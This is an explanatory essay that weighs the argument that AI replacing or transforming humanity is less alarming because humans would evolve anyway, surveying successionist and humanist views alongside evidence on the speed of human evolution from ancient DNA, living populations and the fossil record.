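# If Humans Would Evolve Anyway: Natural Evolution as a Baseline for Judging Change by AI

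## What is the argument from human evolution?

The argument from human evolution is a way of judging how bad it would be for artificial intelligence (AI) to transform or replace humanity, by comparing that future with the one humans would have had without any new technology. Given enough time, humans would evolve to differ from people today as much as people today differ from their remote ancestors, and hardly anyone worries about this. On this view, a comparable change through AI should not be so alarming either.

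Writers seldom set the argument out in full. In steps, it runs like this:

1. Over a long enough time humans would change beyond recognition even if they built no new technology.
2. We do not regard that prospect as a catastrophe.
3. Change through AI differs from it in no way that matters morally.
4. So change through AI is not distinctively bad.

People take line 4 in a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, change through AI is less bad than it seems, because some of what people would mourn, such as the present human body or present human tastes, was going to disappear anyway. In the stronger sense, it is not bad at all. The weaker conclusion can hold even if premise 3 is only roughly true, but the stronger one can't, because a single important difference, such as the machines killing people, would make the AI case bad no matter how humans would have evolved.

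The argument can also be run in reverse, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer either direction. Someone who is sure that losing everything recognisably human would be terrible can keep premises 1 and 3 and reject premise 2. On that view, undirected evolution also looks like a catastrophe, though a slow one, and people should steer it.

Premise 1 is a question for biology about how fast humans are evolving and whether a million years of evolution would make them unrecognisable. Premise 2 depends on whether evolution left alone would preserve what people value, since people may be calm about the far future only because they have not pictured it. Premise 3 depends on whether gradual change and descent from human parents make a moral difference, and on whether someone who accepts that human values will change anyway can consistently fear AI. The step to line 4 also assumes that a loss matters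 less if it would have happened anyway. A humanist may object to the whole comparison, arguing that the present human form is worth preserving.

### The biology behind the first premise

Chancellor and van Wyhe, in *Darwin's Origin of species, first edition (1859)*, separate two claims in Charles Darwin's book: that species descend by natural means from earlier species, and that natural selection explains how they change and become adapted.

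Biologists now describe this in terms of alleles, the different versions of a stretch of DNA found in a population. The blood groups A, B and O, for example, come from different alleles of one gene. Mutation, which is random change in DNA, keeps producing new alleles. In natural selection, carriers of some inherited traits leave more surviving offspring, so the alleles behind those traits become more common. Genetic drift is change in how common an allele is through chance alone. If the only carriers of a rare allele on a small island are three people who happen to have no children, the allele disappears from the island, however useful it was. Drift is stronger in small populations because such accidents mostly cancel out in a population of millions.

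A species is a changing population, not a fixed type. A lineage can become a new species without dying out. No mother gives birth to a child of another species, but after enough generations the population may be so unlike its ancestors that a biologist would give it a new name. Darwin accepted how arbitrary this makes the boundary. In the closing chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (Friends of Darwin's online copy), he writes that the only distinction between species and well-marked varieties is that intermediate forms still connect the varieties, while those that connected the species existed only in the past.

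Humans also change by cultural evolution, in which learned practices and values change because people copy and keep some of them more than others. It requires no change in DNA and can produce large changes within one lifetime. Premise 1 could be about bodies and inherited minds or about values and ways of life, and evidence for one kind of change is not evidence for the other.

### Transformation and replacement

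"Change" in the argument can mean transformation or replacement, which are very different. In transformation, existing people or their offspring become something different, as when humans slowly evolve into a new species. In replacement, humans die out or lose their place, and other beings, such as AIs, take it. A population of AIs that outlasts humanity is replacement, even if the last humans died in comfort. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, philosophers disagree about whether a person whose brain is copied and run on a computer has changed or has died and left a likeness.

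According to an essay in The Conversation on the year one million, a species can go extinct, branch into several, or change. The essay also reports that a mammal species typically lasts about a million years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000. The natural future that the argument uses for comparison therefore includes both extinction and gradual change. Premise 2 is plausible only for gradual change, which people picture as a long chain of children, each with parents who wanted them. Few people are as calm about natural extinction, and nobody calls an asteroid harmless just because it is natural.

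The same essay describes people who value an unbroken chain from Palaeolithic ancestors to future selves. They would probably accept humans evolving into strange new forms but still think software people and AI go too far. They grant premises 1 and 2 but deny premise 3, and they are not obviously confused.

Émile Torres (2026) gives less weight to the line between transforming humans and replacing them. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* objects to the popular term for the wish that AI should inherit the world. Torres argues that the term obscures a larger group who reject replacement by AI but still want "posthumans" to take over from the biological species, provided that these are transformed versions of us. Torres also ties that outlook to a wish for human extinction. If Torres is right, a change is not harmless just because it is called a "transformation".

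In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander looks for the difference in how the change comes about. He asks the reader to imagine an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, presumably conscious, and have hopes of their own. Alexander bets that even an enthusiast for digital successors would side with the humans, and he attributes this to basic rights of life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI did not want to replace people by force. But natural selection works partly through early death, so it is an odd standard for acceptable change.

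### Deep time from Darwin to Rees

The argument starts from Darwin's inference, on the last pages of the *Origin*, that "not one living species will transmit its unaltered likeness to a distant futurity." Darwin Online's collation of the editions shows the same wording from 1859 to 1872. Darwin was generalising from the past and did not single out humans. He added that very few living species will leave descendants of any kind in the far future, because most species in each genus, and every species in many genera, have died out. As a forecast for humans, this would make extinction the usual fate and transformation the lucky one. However, Darwin did expect the common and widespread species of dominant groups to be the ones that leave descendants, and humans are certainly widespread.

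Darwin found the long history of life reassuring. Since no cataclysm had ever desolated the whole world, he expected a long and secure future, and since natural selection works for the good of each being, he wrote that bodies and minds "will tend to progress towards perfection." Biologists no longer accept that last claim. Selection favours whatever leaves more offspring in present conditions, which may not be what people would call better. The anthropology magazine Sapiens describes the picture of evolution as a climb towards humanity as debunked, though education, policy and business still echo it. Some descriptions of AI also echo it by presenting AI as the next step in the climb.

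H. G. Wells, who studied biology under Darwin's ally T. H. Huxley, applied the idea to people. His "The Man of the Year Million" appeared in the *Pall Mall Gazette* on 6 November 1893, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Wells, H G*; the 1883 date in The Conversation is an error. Wells imagined that natural selection would finally turn humans into creatures with huge heads and eyes, delicate hands and shrunken bodies, living underground in baths of nutrients after the Sun had cooled. In *The Time Machine* (1895), humanity has split by the year 802,701 into two species, the gentle and feeble Eloi and the Morlocks who labour beneath them. Wells was attacking complacency by suggesting that evolution might make people helpless or brutal, and that this might begin with the class divisions of Victorian England.

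Yet in "Human Evolution, An Artificial Process" (1896), Wells argued that inherited human nature had hardly changed since the Stone Age. He attributed the differences between civilised people and their ancestors to learning, a process now called cultural evolution.

In his essay "The Last Judgment" (1927; online edition, Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2016), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of the mathematical theory of natural selection, imagined the next forty million years. Most of his humans barely evolve, which is surprising if one starts from premise 1. By the year five million, the people of Earth have abolished natural selection. They live about three thousand years and have kept the body much as it was, "largely on aesthetic grounds", though they have lost their teeth and bred out nearly all sense of pain. The narrator remarks that evolution is "more pleasant to direct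 than to undergo." The people of Earth are happy and do not look ahead. Their use of tidal power slowly draws the Moon in, and they die when it breaks up.

Meanwhile, a few hundred thousand volunteers breed their descendants for life on Venus. Within ten thousand years they have produced a race that can live at a tenth of Earth's oxygen pressure. Later generations lose pity and any personal preference about mates, and gain a sense that keeps each of them under the influence of the community's voice day and night. The last crew members to arrive from Earth can no longer interbreed with the Venusians, who experiment on them.

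In the epilogue, Haldane's own ideal lay "somewhere in between". He saw no reason why the future should match it, since natural processes produce human ideals and do not conform to them. He wanted readers to think on a proper time-scale, and held that humanity would have to enlarge its will as it had enlarged its intellect, or perish. Events on both planets in the story are awkward for the argument from evolution. On Earth, people stay recognisable for tens of millions of years because they choose to. On Venus, they change completely, in an unbroken line of descent, and the result is hard to read about without some horror.

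Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species over some two billion years, the last of them on Neptune. In the preface, in the Project Gutenberg text, Stapledon describes the book as a "not wholly impossible" account of the future of man, relevant to the change then taking place in man's outlook. Present-day people are the First Men. Some later species arise by natural selection after a near-extinction and others by design. The Third Men build the Fourth, gigantic brains that come to rule their makers. Stapledon counts them all as men. He used the time-scale to weaken the reader's attachment to one passing form of humanity. Of these writers, he comes closest to the mood of the modern argument, but partly because he applies the word "human" to cases that look much like replacement.

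The best-known recent version of this idea comes from the astronomer Martin Rees. In books and lectures, he says that the Sun is less than halfway through its life, and that the creatures that witness its end, about six billion years from now, will be as different from us as we are from bacteria. He concludes that we should take care, because people who see humans as the culmination of evolution underrate how much a disaster in this century would cut off. He also expects technology to drive later change much faster than Darwinian selection could.

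### Who makes the comparison about AI

Many people now describe AI as a stage in evolution, but fewer make the argument in the four steps above. The economist Robin Hanson is the clearest example. He compares a future with AI to one without it, in which our descendants still come to differ greatly from us, and doubts that the future with AI deserves so much more fear.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues instead from the greater moral value of a successor. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition of a "worthy successor" as an entity with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and therefore more moral value. Faggella expects humans to "fade out" soon after machines reach general intelligence, and hopes only to make the exit a good one. Sigal Samuel attended his symposium in New York in September 2025,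 along with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella said there that trying to preserve the species as it is would be silly, and asked whether humanity is the best carrier for the flame of consciousness. His remark about preserving the species is close to premise 1, but his conclusion rests on the claim that the successor would be worth more. If that claim were true, the conclusion would hold even for a species that never evolved.

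Others in this group also argue from different premises. In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital minds. This is a charge of unfair partiality and doesn't depend on a forecast about biology. Samuel reports that Guillaume Verdon, who founded the pro-technology movement effective accelerationism, has faith that the universe is driven towards more intelligent systems. This extends Darwin's idea of progress towards perfection to the whole universe. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, in the press essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, compares AIs to children and sees nothing "sacred about human DNA". If the comparison to children holds, it would support premise 3. David Shapiro (2026), who used to hold a similar view, describes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* a small but growing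 group who see humans as a stepping stone in the evolution of life.

Samuel accepts premise 1 and rejects the conclusion. She agrees with the successionists that humans will not look the same "a thousand or a million years from now". Farming diets have already reshaped our jaws. She also thinks a humanism that finds value only in people as they currently exist is too weak a guide. But she argues that value is always value to someone and that humans are valuable to themselves, so she calls for a new humanism for deciding which changes to embrace and which to refuse. She passes quickly over the difference between a thousand years, which is only about forty human generations, and a million.

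## Are humans still evolving, and how fast?

Many people once thought that culture and medicine had ended human evolution, because in rich countries almost every child now lives long enough to become a parent. According to Time, the biologist Steve Jones of University College London used to think that human evolution was nearing its end. If Jones was right, the argument's first premise is doubtful, because a species that has stopped evolving won't become unrecognisable however long it lasts.

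But selection can work without anyone dying young. It continues if some people have four children and others have none, so long as inherited traits explain part of the difference. Culture could also speed evolution up as well as slow it down, because it exposes people to new diets, diseases and crowded settlements that change which alleles are useful.

### Evidence from ancient DNA

Geneticists used to infer past selection from the traces it left in the DNA of living people. They can now use DNA from old skeletons to track changes in allele frequencies directly. The largest study of this kind, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), covers 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the neighbouring Near East over the past 18,000 years, 10,016 of them with new data, as well as 6,438 modern people.

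Migration makes such data hard to interpret. When farmers or herders moved into Europe, they brought their own alleles with them, so an allele could become common there without being useful. To correct for this, Akbari and colleagues measured how closely each individual was related to every other. For each of 9.7 million variants, they then tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict the allele's frequency better than ancestry alone. Where an allele kept rising or falling by more than ancestry could explain, they inferred directional selection, which pushes a frequency one way. Before the correction, the inherited component of height seemed to have changed by more than chance could plausibly explain, but that signal disappeared once ancestry was taken into account.

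They found 479 places in the genome, or loci, with a probability of directional selection above 99%. No earlier study had found more than 21. A looser threshold gives 7,689 loci outside the HLA region, a dense cluster of immune genes. About half of these should be false positives, which implies more than 3,800 real cases. The selection coefficient (s) is the proportional advantage or disadvantage that an allele gives per generation. Its median was 0.86% among the best-supported cases outside the HLA region.

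Even so, directional selection explains only about 2% of the change in allele frequencies over the period. Migration, drift and selection that kept changing direction explain the rest. Frequencies changed so much overall that even that 2% involves thousands of loci.

Five earlier scans had reported 38 separate signals outside the HLA region, but 20 of these failed to replicate, mostly because the older methods had not fully removed the effects of population mixture. The same fault does not seem to explain the new list. When Akbari and colleagues ran their method on simulated populations with migration but no directional selection, the pattern they had found in the real data did not appear.

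These are some of the changes that Akbari and colleagues reconstructed:

| Gene and effect of the allele today | Change in frequency | Period |
|---|---|---|
| HLA-DQB1, higher risk of coeliac disease | about 0% to 20% | past 4,000 years |
| ABO, blood group B | about 0% to 10% | past 6,000 years |
| TCHH, straight hair and male baldness | about 50% to 20% | past 7,000 years |
| TYK2, higher risk of tuberculosis | about 0% to 9%, then down to 3% | rise from 9,000 to 3,000 years ago, fall since |
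| HFE, harmful build-up of iron | about 1% to 5%, then down to 4% | rise from 5,000 to 2,000 years ago, fall since |

The allele for coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the gut, is one of the fastest cases of selection, with a selection coefficient (s) of 4.4%. People with two copies are 19 times as susceptible to the disease, yet the allele spread among people who grew wheat, presumably because it protected them against some infection.

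A big change in an allele's frequency can also make very little difference to how people look. The baldness allele's frequency fell by 30 percentage points in 7,000 years, but Akbari and colleagues estimate that this lowered baldness by just 1.8%.

The reversals matter most for any forecast, because projecting the alleles involved forward from 1000 BC would have given the wrong direction. The TYK2 allele spread for 6,000 years and has been declining for the past 3,000, perhaps because tuberculosis became widespread. More than 80% of people with two copies develop clinically significant tuberculosis. The HFE case is less clear because the allele's recent fall is too small to be significant on its own, although the contrast with its earlier rise is highly significant. An allele that raises the risk of multiple sclerosis rose to a frequency of about 16%, then began to fall about 2,000 years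 ago.

Akbari and colleagues also found that selection on immune and metabolic traits was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming, probably because people lived in denser settlements, ate new foods and lived close to animals. On this evidence, humans in West Eurasia kept evolving as their culture changed, and culture probably sped up their evolution.

### Body fat, skin colour and test scores

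Most traits depend on thousands of alleles with tiny effects. Geneticists study them together using a polygenic score, which adds up a person's alleles, weighting each by its measured effect on a trait in people today. Akbari and colleagues tested whether average scores changed more than ancestry and drift could explain.

Over 10,000 years, the score for body fat fell by about 1.04 standard deviations, the score for darker skin by 1.80 and the score for schizophrenia by 0.74. The scores that today predict intelligence test results, years of schooling and household income rose by 0.74, 0.63 and 1.12 respectively. A rise of one standard deviation is large for a population average. If the spread stayed the same, it would put an average person from the later population at about the 84th percentile of the earlier one.

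But a polygenic score captures only part of what people inherit for a trait, and the same alleles can have different effects in another environment. The scores for schooling and income are especially hard to interpret because neither existed in the Stone Age. The alleles that raise these scores overlap heavily with alleles that lower traits linked to type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. Brain volume showed no signal of selection. Most of the rise in the three cognitive and social scores happened more than 2,000 years ago, after which the scores levelled off.

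These alleles did change in frequency. Akbari and colleagues found the schooling signal again when they used effects measured in East Asians, whose population history could not have produced a false trend in Europe. No one knows what the alleles did for their carriers. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* states that the results "do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier."

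The data also come from one part of the world. David Reich, the study's senior author, expects that similar pressures acted on some of the same traits elsewhere, but geneticists have not yet tested this with the new method in East Asia, Africa or the Americas.

### How long an allele takes to spread

We can calculate how quickly a selection coefficient of 0.86% would change an allele's frequency, *p*. In the simplest model of selection, the logarithm of the allele's odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), grows by a fixed amount each generation. For the allele to go from 1% to 99%, this logarithm has to rise from about −4.6 to +4.6, an increase of 9.19.

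The fixed amount depends on the definition of s. Everyone carries two copies of each locus outside the sex chromosomes. If s is the advantage that each copy gives, the log odds grow by s per generation. At s = 0.86%, the allele takes 9.19/0.0086, or about 1,070 generations, which is some 31,000 years at 29 years per generation. Akbari and colleagues count time in units of two generations, so on their scale the log odds grow by only s/2 per generation, and the allele takes about 2,140 generations, or 62,000 years.

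The longer figure fits the paper's data better. The baldness allele had a selection coefficient (s) of −0.9% and started at a frequency of about 50%. After 7,000 years, its frequency would have fallen to 10% if it changed at a rate of s, or to 25% at s/2. The observed frequency is about 20%.

Under steady selection, a typical allele among the best-supported cases would take several times as long to spread through a population as the time since farming began. In a thousand years, its frequency would rise from 50% to about 54%. Even the most strongly selected of these alleles outside the HLA region, with an s of 4.3%, would take over 12,000 years to go from 1% to 99%.

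### Selection in living populations

The Framingham Heart Study has tracked the health of people in a Massachusetts town since 1948. In *Natural Selection in a Contemporary Human Population*, Byars, Ewbank and colleagues (2009) used its data to test whether selection was still acting. They looked at which women had more children and estimated how far the women's traits were inherited. The simplest way to forecast how a trait will change in the next generation is to take the parents' average difference from the population average, counting each parent once per child, and multiply it by the share of differences in the trait that people inherit. Byars and colleagues also accounted for correlations between traits.

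The sample was 2,238 women past menopause. Shorter, slightly heavier women tended to have more children, as did women with lower blood pressure and cholesterol. The model predicts that after ten generations the average woman would be about 2 cm shorter and 1 kg heavier, have her first child five months earlier, and reach menopause ten months later. Stephen Stearns, who led the team, said in Yale Alumni Magazine that these changes would arrive by 2309. Time magazine gave the year as 2409, which would imply forty-year generations.

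These changes are small for three centuries, and they are projected on the assumption that the town's way of life stays the same. The demographer Douglas Ewbank, a co-author, told Time that a new school-lunch programme could wipe them out. He added that the women of the future would still be 2 cm shorter than they would have been without selection. Both can be true because selection may be making women shorter while diet makes them taller.

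Jones, responding to the same study, conceded that selection still works through differences in fertility but argued that it has slowed greatly. Older fathers pass on more mutations, and fewer men now have children late in life with several women, so the supply of new variation has fallen. This is a fair point about the very long run, but it matters less over the next few thousand years, because selection has mostly worked on variation that people already had, and plenty of that is left. In the ancient-DNA study, roughly two thirds of the favoured alleles were either the original version of the gene or far older than the episode of selection.

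### Inherited differences in fertility

Selection on fertility is the easiest kind to predict. If some people inherit a tendency to have more children, or to start earlier, the alleles responsible will spread for as long as conditions let them have that effect. *The Biodemography of Fertility*, a review of the genetics of family size, cites a historical Canadian population in which large families were the norm and conditions were stable. Women's age at first birth there fell by about three years in 140 years, which the researchers who studied the population attributed to natural selection. That is about fifteen times faster per generation than the Framingham projection.

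In most rich countries, meanwhile, women have been having their first child later. Education, work and contraception have delayed births far more than selection has moved them earlier. Inherited differences in timing may still be changing despite this trend, as with height in Framingham.

The most detailed evidence comes from Iceland. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) compared a polygenic score for education with family size in 109,120 people. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer. Nearly all of this difference comes from children born to mothers aged 21 or younger and fathers aged 22 or younger, and the association vanishes when those children are excluded.

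People with high scores stay in education longer and put off having children, but this explains only part of the pattern, which was almost the same among women who had all left school after the compulsory ten years. Kong and colleagues suspect that the score also reflects a tendency to plan ahead.

The score has been falling as a result. Icelanders with higher scores live longer, so the oldest people in the sample had unusually high scores, which distorts comparisons between birth years. Kong and colleagues therefore looked at people born from 1940 onwards and found a fall of about 0.012 standard deviations per decade. A separate calculation based on the number and timing of births gave a fall of 0.010 per decade, which they took as a reasonable estimate for people born from 1910 to 1990.

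The score explained less than 4% of the differences in schooling between Icelanders. Assuming the remaining inherited differences behave in the same way, Kong and colleagues estimate that selection could be lowering average IQ by 0.3 points per decade. But between 1932 and 1978, measured IQ rose by about 3 points per decade. Many researchers attribute this rise, called the Flynn effect, to changes in society and technology. Kong and colleagues had no data on this trend in Iceland. If it was similar there, environmental change affected IQ about ten times as much as selection did, and hid the decline.

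Studies in other countries found similar speeds, but not always the same direction. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, which covers 409,629 people in Britain, reports that several polygenic scores shifted by about 5% of a standard deviation across thirty years of births. Emigration, or differences in who volunteered for the database, could explain some of this shift. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on education ran in opposite directions in men and women. Studies in the Nordic countries found a similar split. In a long-running Wisconsin study, an inherited tendency towards education reduced the number of children only in men.

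### Are harmful mutations building up?

Some geneticists fear that part of current human evolution is decay, because medicine protects people from the effects of harmful mutations. In *Mutation and Human Exceptionalism*, the geneticist Michael Lynch (2016) estimated how fast this could reduce fitness, the ability to survive and reproduce. A newborn carries about 100 new mutations. If 1% of them are harmful and each of these reduces fitness by about 1%, fitness falls by 1% per generation when selection removes none of them. Lynch says the decline could be 5% under less cautious assumptions. He expects physical and mental performance to suffer and thinks the effect might be measurable in Western societies within a few generations. The brain is a particular concern because mutations in so many genes can affect it.

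Any single harmful allele would spread slowly, even in Lynch's model. Such an allele settles at a frequency of about *u*/*s*, where *u* is the rate at which mutation creates it and *s* is the disadvantage it causes. If treatment cuts *s* to a tenth, the allele eventually becomes ten times as common. But when the remaining disadvantage is 0.1%, half of that increase takes about 700 generations, or some 20,000 years. The total burden could grow sooner because many alleles would be rising at once.

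Maxwell, in *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics*, objects that Lynch did not measure anyone's performance and derived the 1% entirely from a theoretical argument. Maxwell also regards the argument's implications as eugenic, although Lynch recommends no eugenic policy.

*An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal* (Chebib, Jonas and colleagues, 2024) has since provided better evidence from an experiment on mice. The researchers bred 55 lines by mating brothers with sisters for 21 generations, which kept selection weak and let mutations accumulate. They also froze embryos near the start and revived them years later to raise mice with few new mutations alongside the others.

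Litters in the mutating lines grew by 13.5% over the experiment, but the revived mice, living in the same conditions, had even larger litters. Without this comparison, better conditions would have hidden a genetic loss of about 3.6%, much as rising test scores could hide a falling education score.

At the higher human mutation rate, the loss would be about 0.38% per generation, or 3% in 200 years. Chebib and colleagues think the true figure for humans is probably much lower, because inbreeding exposes harmful mutations that a second, healthy copy of the gene would normally mask, and because selection in humans has weakened but not disappeared. However, the measurement's margin of error includes both no loss and a loss equivalent to about 1.2% per human generation, so the experiment doesn't rule out Lynch's figure. It also didn't show how the mice would have fared outside a comfortable laboratory.

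Computer simulations are another reason to doubt a collapse. In *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, simulated populations with 2 to 10 new harmful mutations per person survive because helpful mutations, though fewer, have larger effects and make up for the damage. However, these populations adapt to new conditions 13–55% more slowly.

A steady loss of 0.38% per generation would still reduce fitness by almost a third over 100 generations, or 2,900 years. That assumes no selection against the damage throughout, but selection would start removing it again once it affected who could have children. Over the next few centuries, people would probably need more medical care, and they might be in more danger if that care ever broke down.

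### What these rates can and cannot predict

We can safely predict that humans will keep evolving as long as people have different numbers of children and inherited traits explain some of the difference. We can also reasonably forecast their evolution over the next few generations if living conditions stay much the same.

Longer forecasts soon become absurd. At Iceland's rate of 0.010 standard deviations per decade, the score would fall by ten standard deviations in ten thousand years. In ancient West Eurasia, a comparable score rose by only 0.63 over the past ten thousand years. The comparison is rough because the two scores are not identical, but the modern trend is about sixteen times as fast and in the opposite direction, so it can't have lasted long. Kong and colleagues suggest that it may be temporary or part of a cycle.

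The ancient rates can't simply be extended either. If selection had been this widespread and steady for tens of thousands of years, there should be many alleles that everyone carries in one part of the world and nobody carries in another, but there are only a handful. Akbari and colleagues say the simplest explanation is that selection coefficients keep changing, as they did for TYK2. They also suggest that there was more selection than usual in the past 10,000 years because ways of life changed so quickly. In either case, selection on a typical allele is unlikely to stay the same for anything close to the 62,000 years the allele would need.

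Polygenic traits also often have a best value in a given environment, and people far above or below it leave fewer children. When the environment changes, the average moves towards the new best value. In the theory that Akbari and colleagues cite, this directional change ends after about 100 generations. The fall in the body-fat score may therefore be a one-off adjustment to farming, in which case it would be wrong to expect a fall of another standard deviation in each of the next ten millennia.

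Chance won't make up much of the difference while the population stays large. Lynch puts the current effective population size, which determines how strong drift is, at around a billion. In a single well-mixed population of that size, drift would typically move an allele at a frequency of 50% by a thousandth of a percentage point per generation. Selection at the median strength would move it by about a tenth of a point, a hundred times as much. A collapse in numbers, or a long separation between small groups, would make drift important again.

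Humans in the first premise build no new technology, but they would still have farms, cities, hospitals and contraception. These already influence who has children and which alleles help, and the fastest changes in the ancient-DNA record came after people took up farming. So the "natural" future in the comparison is partly a product of older technology. Its course over the next ten thousand years would depend heavily on how people lived, which can't be predicted from genetic trends. For much longer periods, the fossil record is a better guide because it shows how far whole lineages changed.

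## Would a million years make humans unrecognisable?

Extending today's rates of change over a million years would usually give the wrong answer, because most fast evolution later stalls or reverses. Oregon State University uses height as an example in a news release about research by its zoologist Josef Uyeda. People are two or three inches taller than they were 200 years ago, but that doesn't mean they will be two or three feet taller in 2,000 years. Better food probably explains most of that gain, but inherited changes often level off too.

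The first premise also needs a standard for "beyond recognition". A reasonable one is whether a person living today would take these descendants for human from how they looked and behaved. A new species name wouldn't be enough, since biologists sometimes name a species based on modest differences in the skull or teeth.

### Why fast evolution does not add up

Fast evolution usually stops because a population gets close to the best value, or optimum, of a trait for its environment. In the standard model, the average changes in each generation by

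*h*²σ²(θ − *z*) / (σ² + ω²)

where *z* is the population's average, θ is the optimum, σ² is the variance of the trait, *h*² is the share of that variance that people inherit, and ω² measures how forgiving selection is of individuals away from the optimum. De Lisle, Punzalan and colleagues (2020), in *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts*, set σ² at 1 and ω² at 3, which is typical of measurements in wild animals. If *h*² is one half, the population closes an eighth of the remaining gap in each generation. It covers half the distance in about five generations and 95% of it in about 23, which for humans is under 700 years. After that it stays put until the optimum moves again. If the optimum moves back, so does the population.

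Biologists call the long-run result stasis, in which a lineage's form fluctuates but shows little lasting change. The best-known evidence is *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts* (Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues, 2011), which combined nearly 8,000 measurements of body size in mammals, birds, lizards and snakes. The measurements came from fossils, comparisons between living species, and historical studies covering a few generations. Over periods shorter than a million years, sizes often changed quickly, but the changes stayed within limits and did not accumulate. Over periods from one million to 360 million years, lineages grew steadily further apart in size. The best-fitting model combined small, bounded fluctuations with rare, large bursts of change.

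Uyeda and colleagues suggest that the fluctuations are responses to local conditions within one broad way of life, and that a burst happens when a lineage permanently adopts a different one. Uyeda said in the university's release that a change lasts only if its cause also lasts and is widespread. A changing climate doesn't seem to be enough, because many species changed little through large climate changes. The biologist Jerry Coyne wrote in *Want evolutionary change?* (2011), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, that he was not convinced by this explanation and that someone should look for the pattern in traits other than body size.

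De Lisle and colleagues offer another explanation for stasis, that lineages whose optimum moved too far died out and the survivors are those whose optimum happened to stay still. In one version of their model, a population at its optimum can grow by half each generation. With the values above, it starts to shrink once the optimum is more than about 1.8 standard deviations away, and it dies out if it can't adapt in time. If this explanation is right, a sudden change that favoured very different humans would be more likely to wipe out the lineage than to transform it. But the model may exaggerate the danger for humans, because people can use clothing, medicine and farming to make up for a poor fit with their surroundings.

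Some of the evidence for slow long-term evolution is an artefact of how biologists draw graphs. They often divide the amount of change by the time it took, then plot that rate against the time. De Lisle and Svensson (2025) explain in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships* that the line almost has to slope downwards, because time is also the denominator of the rate. If the amount of change is unrelated to time, the slope on logarithmic scales is −1. Even pure drift at a constant rate gives a slope of −1/2. In six well-known datasets, differences in the length of time alone explained 99.5% of the variation in how rate was related to time. One of these datasets, mostly on harvested fish, gave the same downward slope even though it covered changes within a single generation, which are not evolution.

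This doesn't remove the evidence for stasis, because Uyeda and colleagues had also plotted the amount of change directly. When De Lisle and Svensson repeated that analysis, they found that change didn't increase with time over short periods, but began to rise at about 72,000 years. A million years is probably the time by which lasting change has become obvious, though it can start to build up much sooner.

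### How large the lasting shifts are

In a much larger study, *Convergence in the size and frequency of macroevolutionary peak-shifts*, Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2026) estimated how big these rare shifts are, using the family trees and body sizes of 21,374 species of mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish. Their model treats the evolution of size as a random walk with occasional jumps to a new optimum. It uses the sizes of today's species to infer which branches of the tree, meaning the stretches between one split and the next, contain a jump.

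They found 2,408 jumps, on about 5.9% of all branches and 6.2% of those for land species. The median jump changed body size by a factor of 1.35 per million years, and the middle half ranged from 1.17 to 1.98. These rates apply only to branches with a jump, so a typical lineage changed less.

A factor of 1.35 would be visible in humans but not alarming. Body size here means mass. If proportions stay the same, height changes with the cube root of mass, so a person who is 170 cm tall and weighs 65 kg would become 188 cm tall and weigh 88 kg. At a factor of 1.98, near the top of the middle half, the same person would be about 213 cm tall and weigh 129 kg, which is taller than almost anyone alive but still obviously human.

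Total change rose quickly with branch length and then levelled off, as expected if a lineage jumps once and then settles down. It would therefore be a mistake to extrapolate the median over ten million years and conclude that people would be 20 times as heavy. Some of the largest jumps were on some of the shortest branches, so a big change within a million years is unusual but possible.

Pagel and colleagues also calculated how far body size could have shifted by chance if nothing had constrained it. The observed shifts were smaller for animals in water, on land and in the air. So animals change little because selection keeps most of them near an optimum that rarely moves far, not because they have too few mutations.

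This study also measures only size, the limitation Coyne pointed out in the earlier one. A lineage could stay at 65 kg for ten million years while its hands, face and behaviour changed completely.

### The growth of the human brain

Brain size in our lineage increased fourfold in about seven million years, then shrank somewhat in recent times. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest hominins, the first members of our lineage after its split from chimpanzees, had brains of around 350 ml. *Homo sapiens* late in the Old Stone Age averaged 1,499 ml.

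*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls covering the past 3.2 million years. Brain volume grew by a factor of about 1.5 every million years, a rise of 0.416 in its natural logarithm. That is faster than the median jump in body size among vertebrates, and our ancestors averaged that rate for three million years.

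Even so, it was slow compared with what evolution can do in the short run. Gingerich estimated that average brain size typically moved by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, about the same as in field studies of living animals. Over 127,600 generations, steps of that size would have added up to about 19,000 standard deviations if they had all gone in one direction, and typically to about 54 if their directions had been random. The actual total was 13, because most of the steps cancelled out.

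The growth was also uneven. Gingerich found little change between 3.2 and 2 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, little change again until 0.7 million, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago. He used graphs of rate against time, but he compared their slopes with those that stasis and random change would produce, a use that De Lisle and Svensson think can be informative. The two periods of growth lasted about 1.2 million years in total. If nearly all the growth happened during them, the brain was growing fast enough in those periods to almost triple in a million years.

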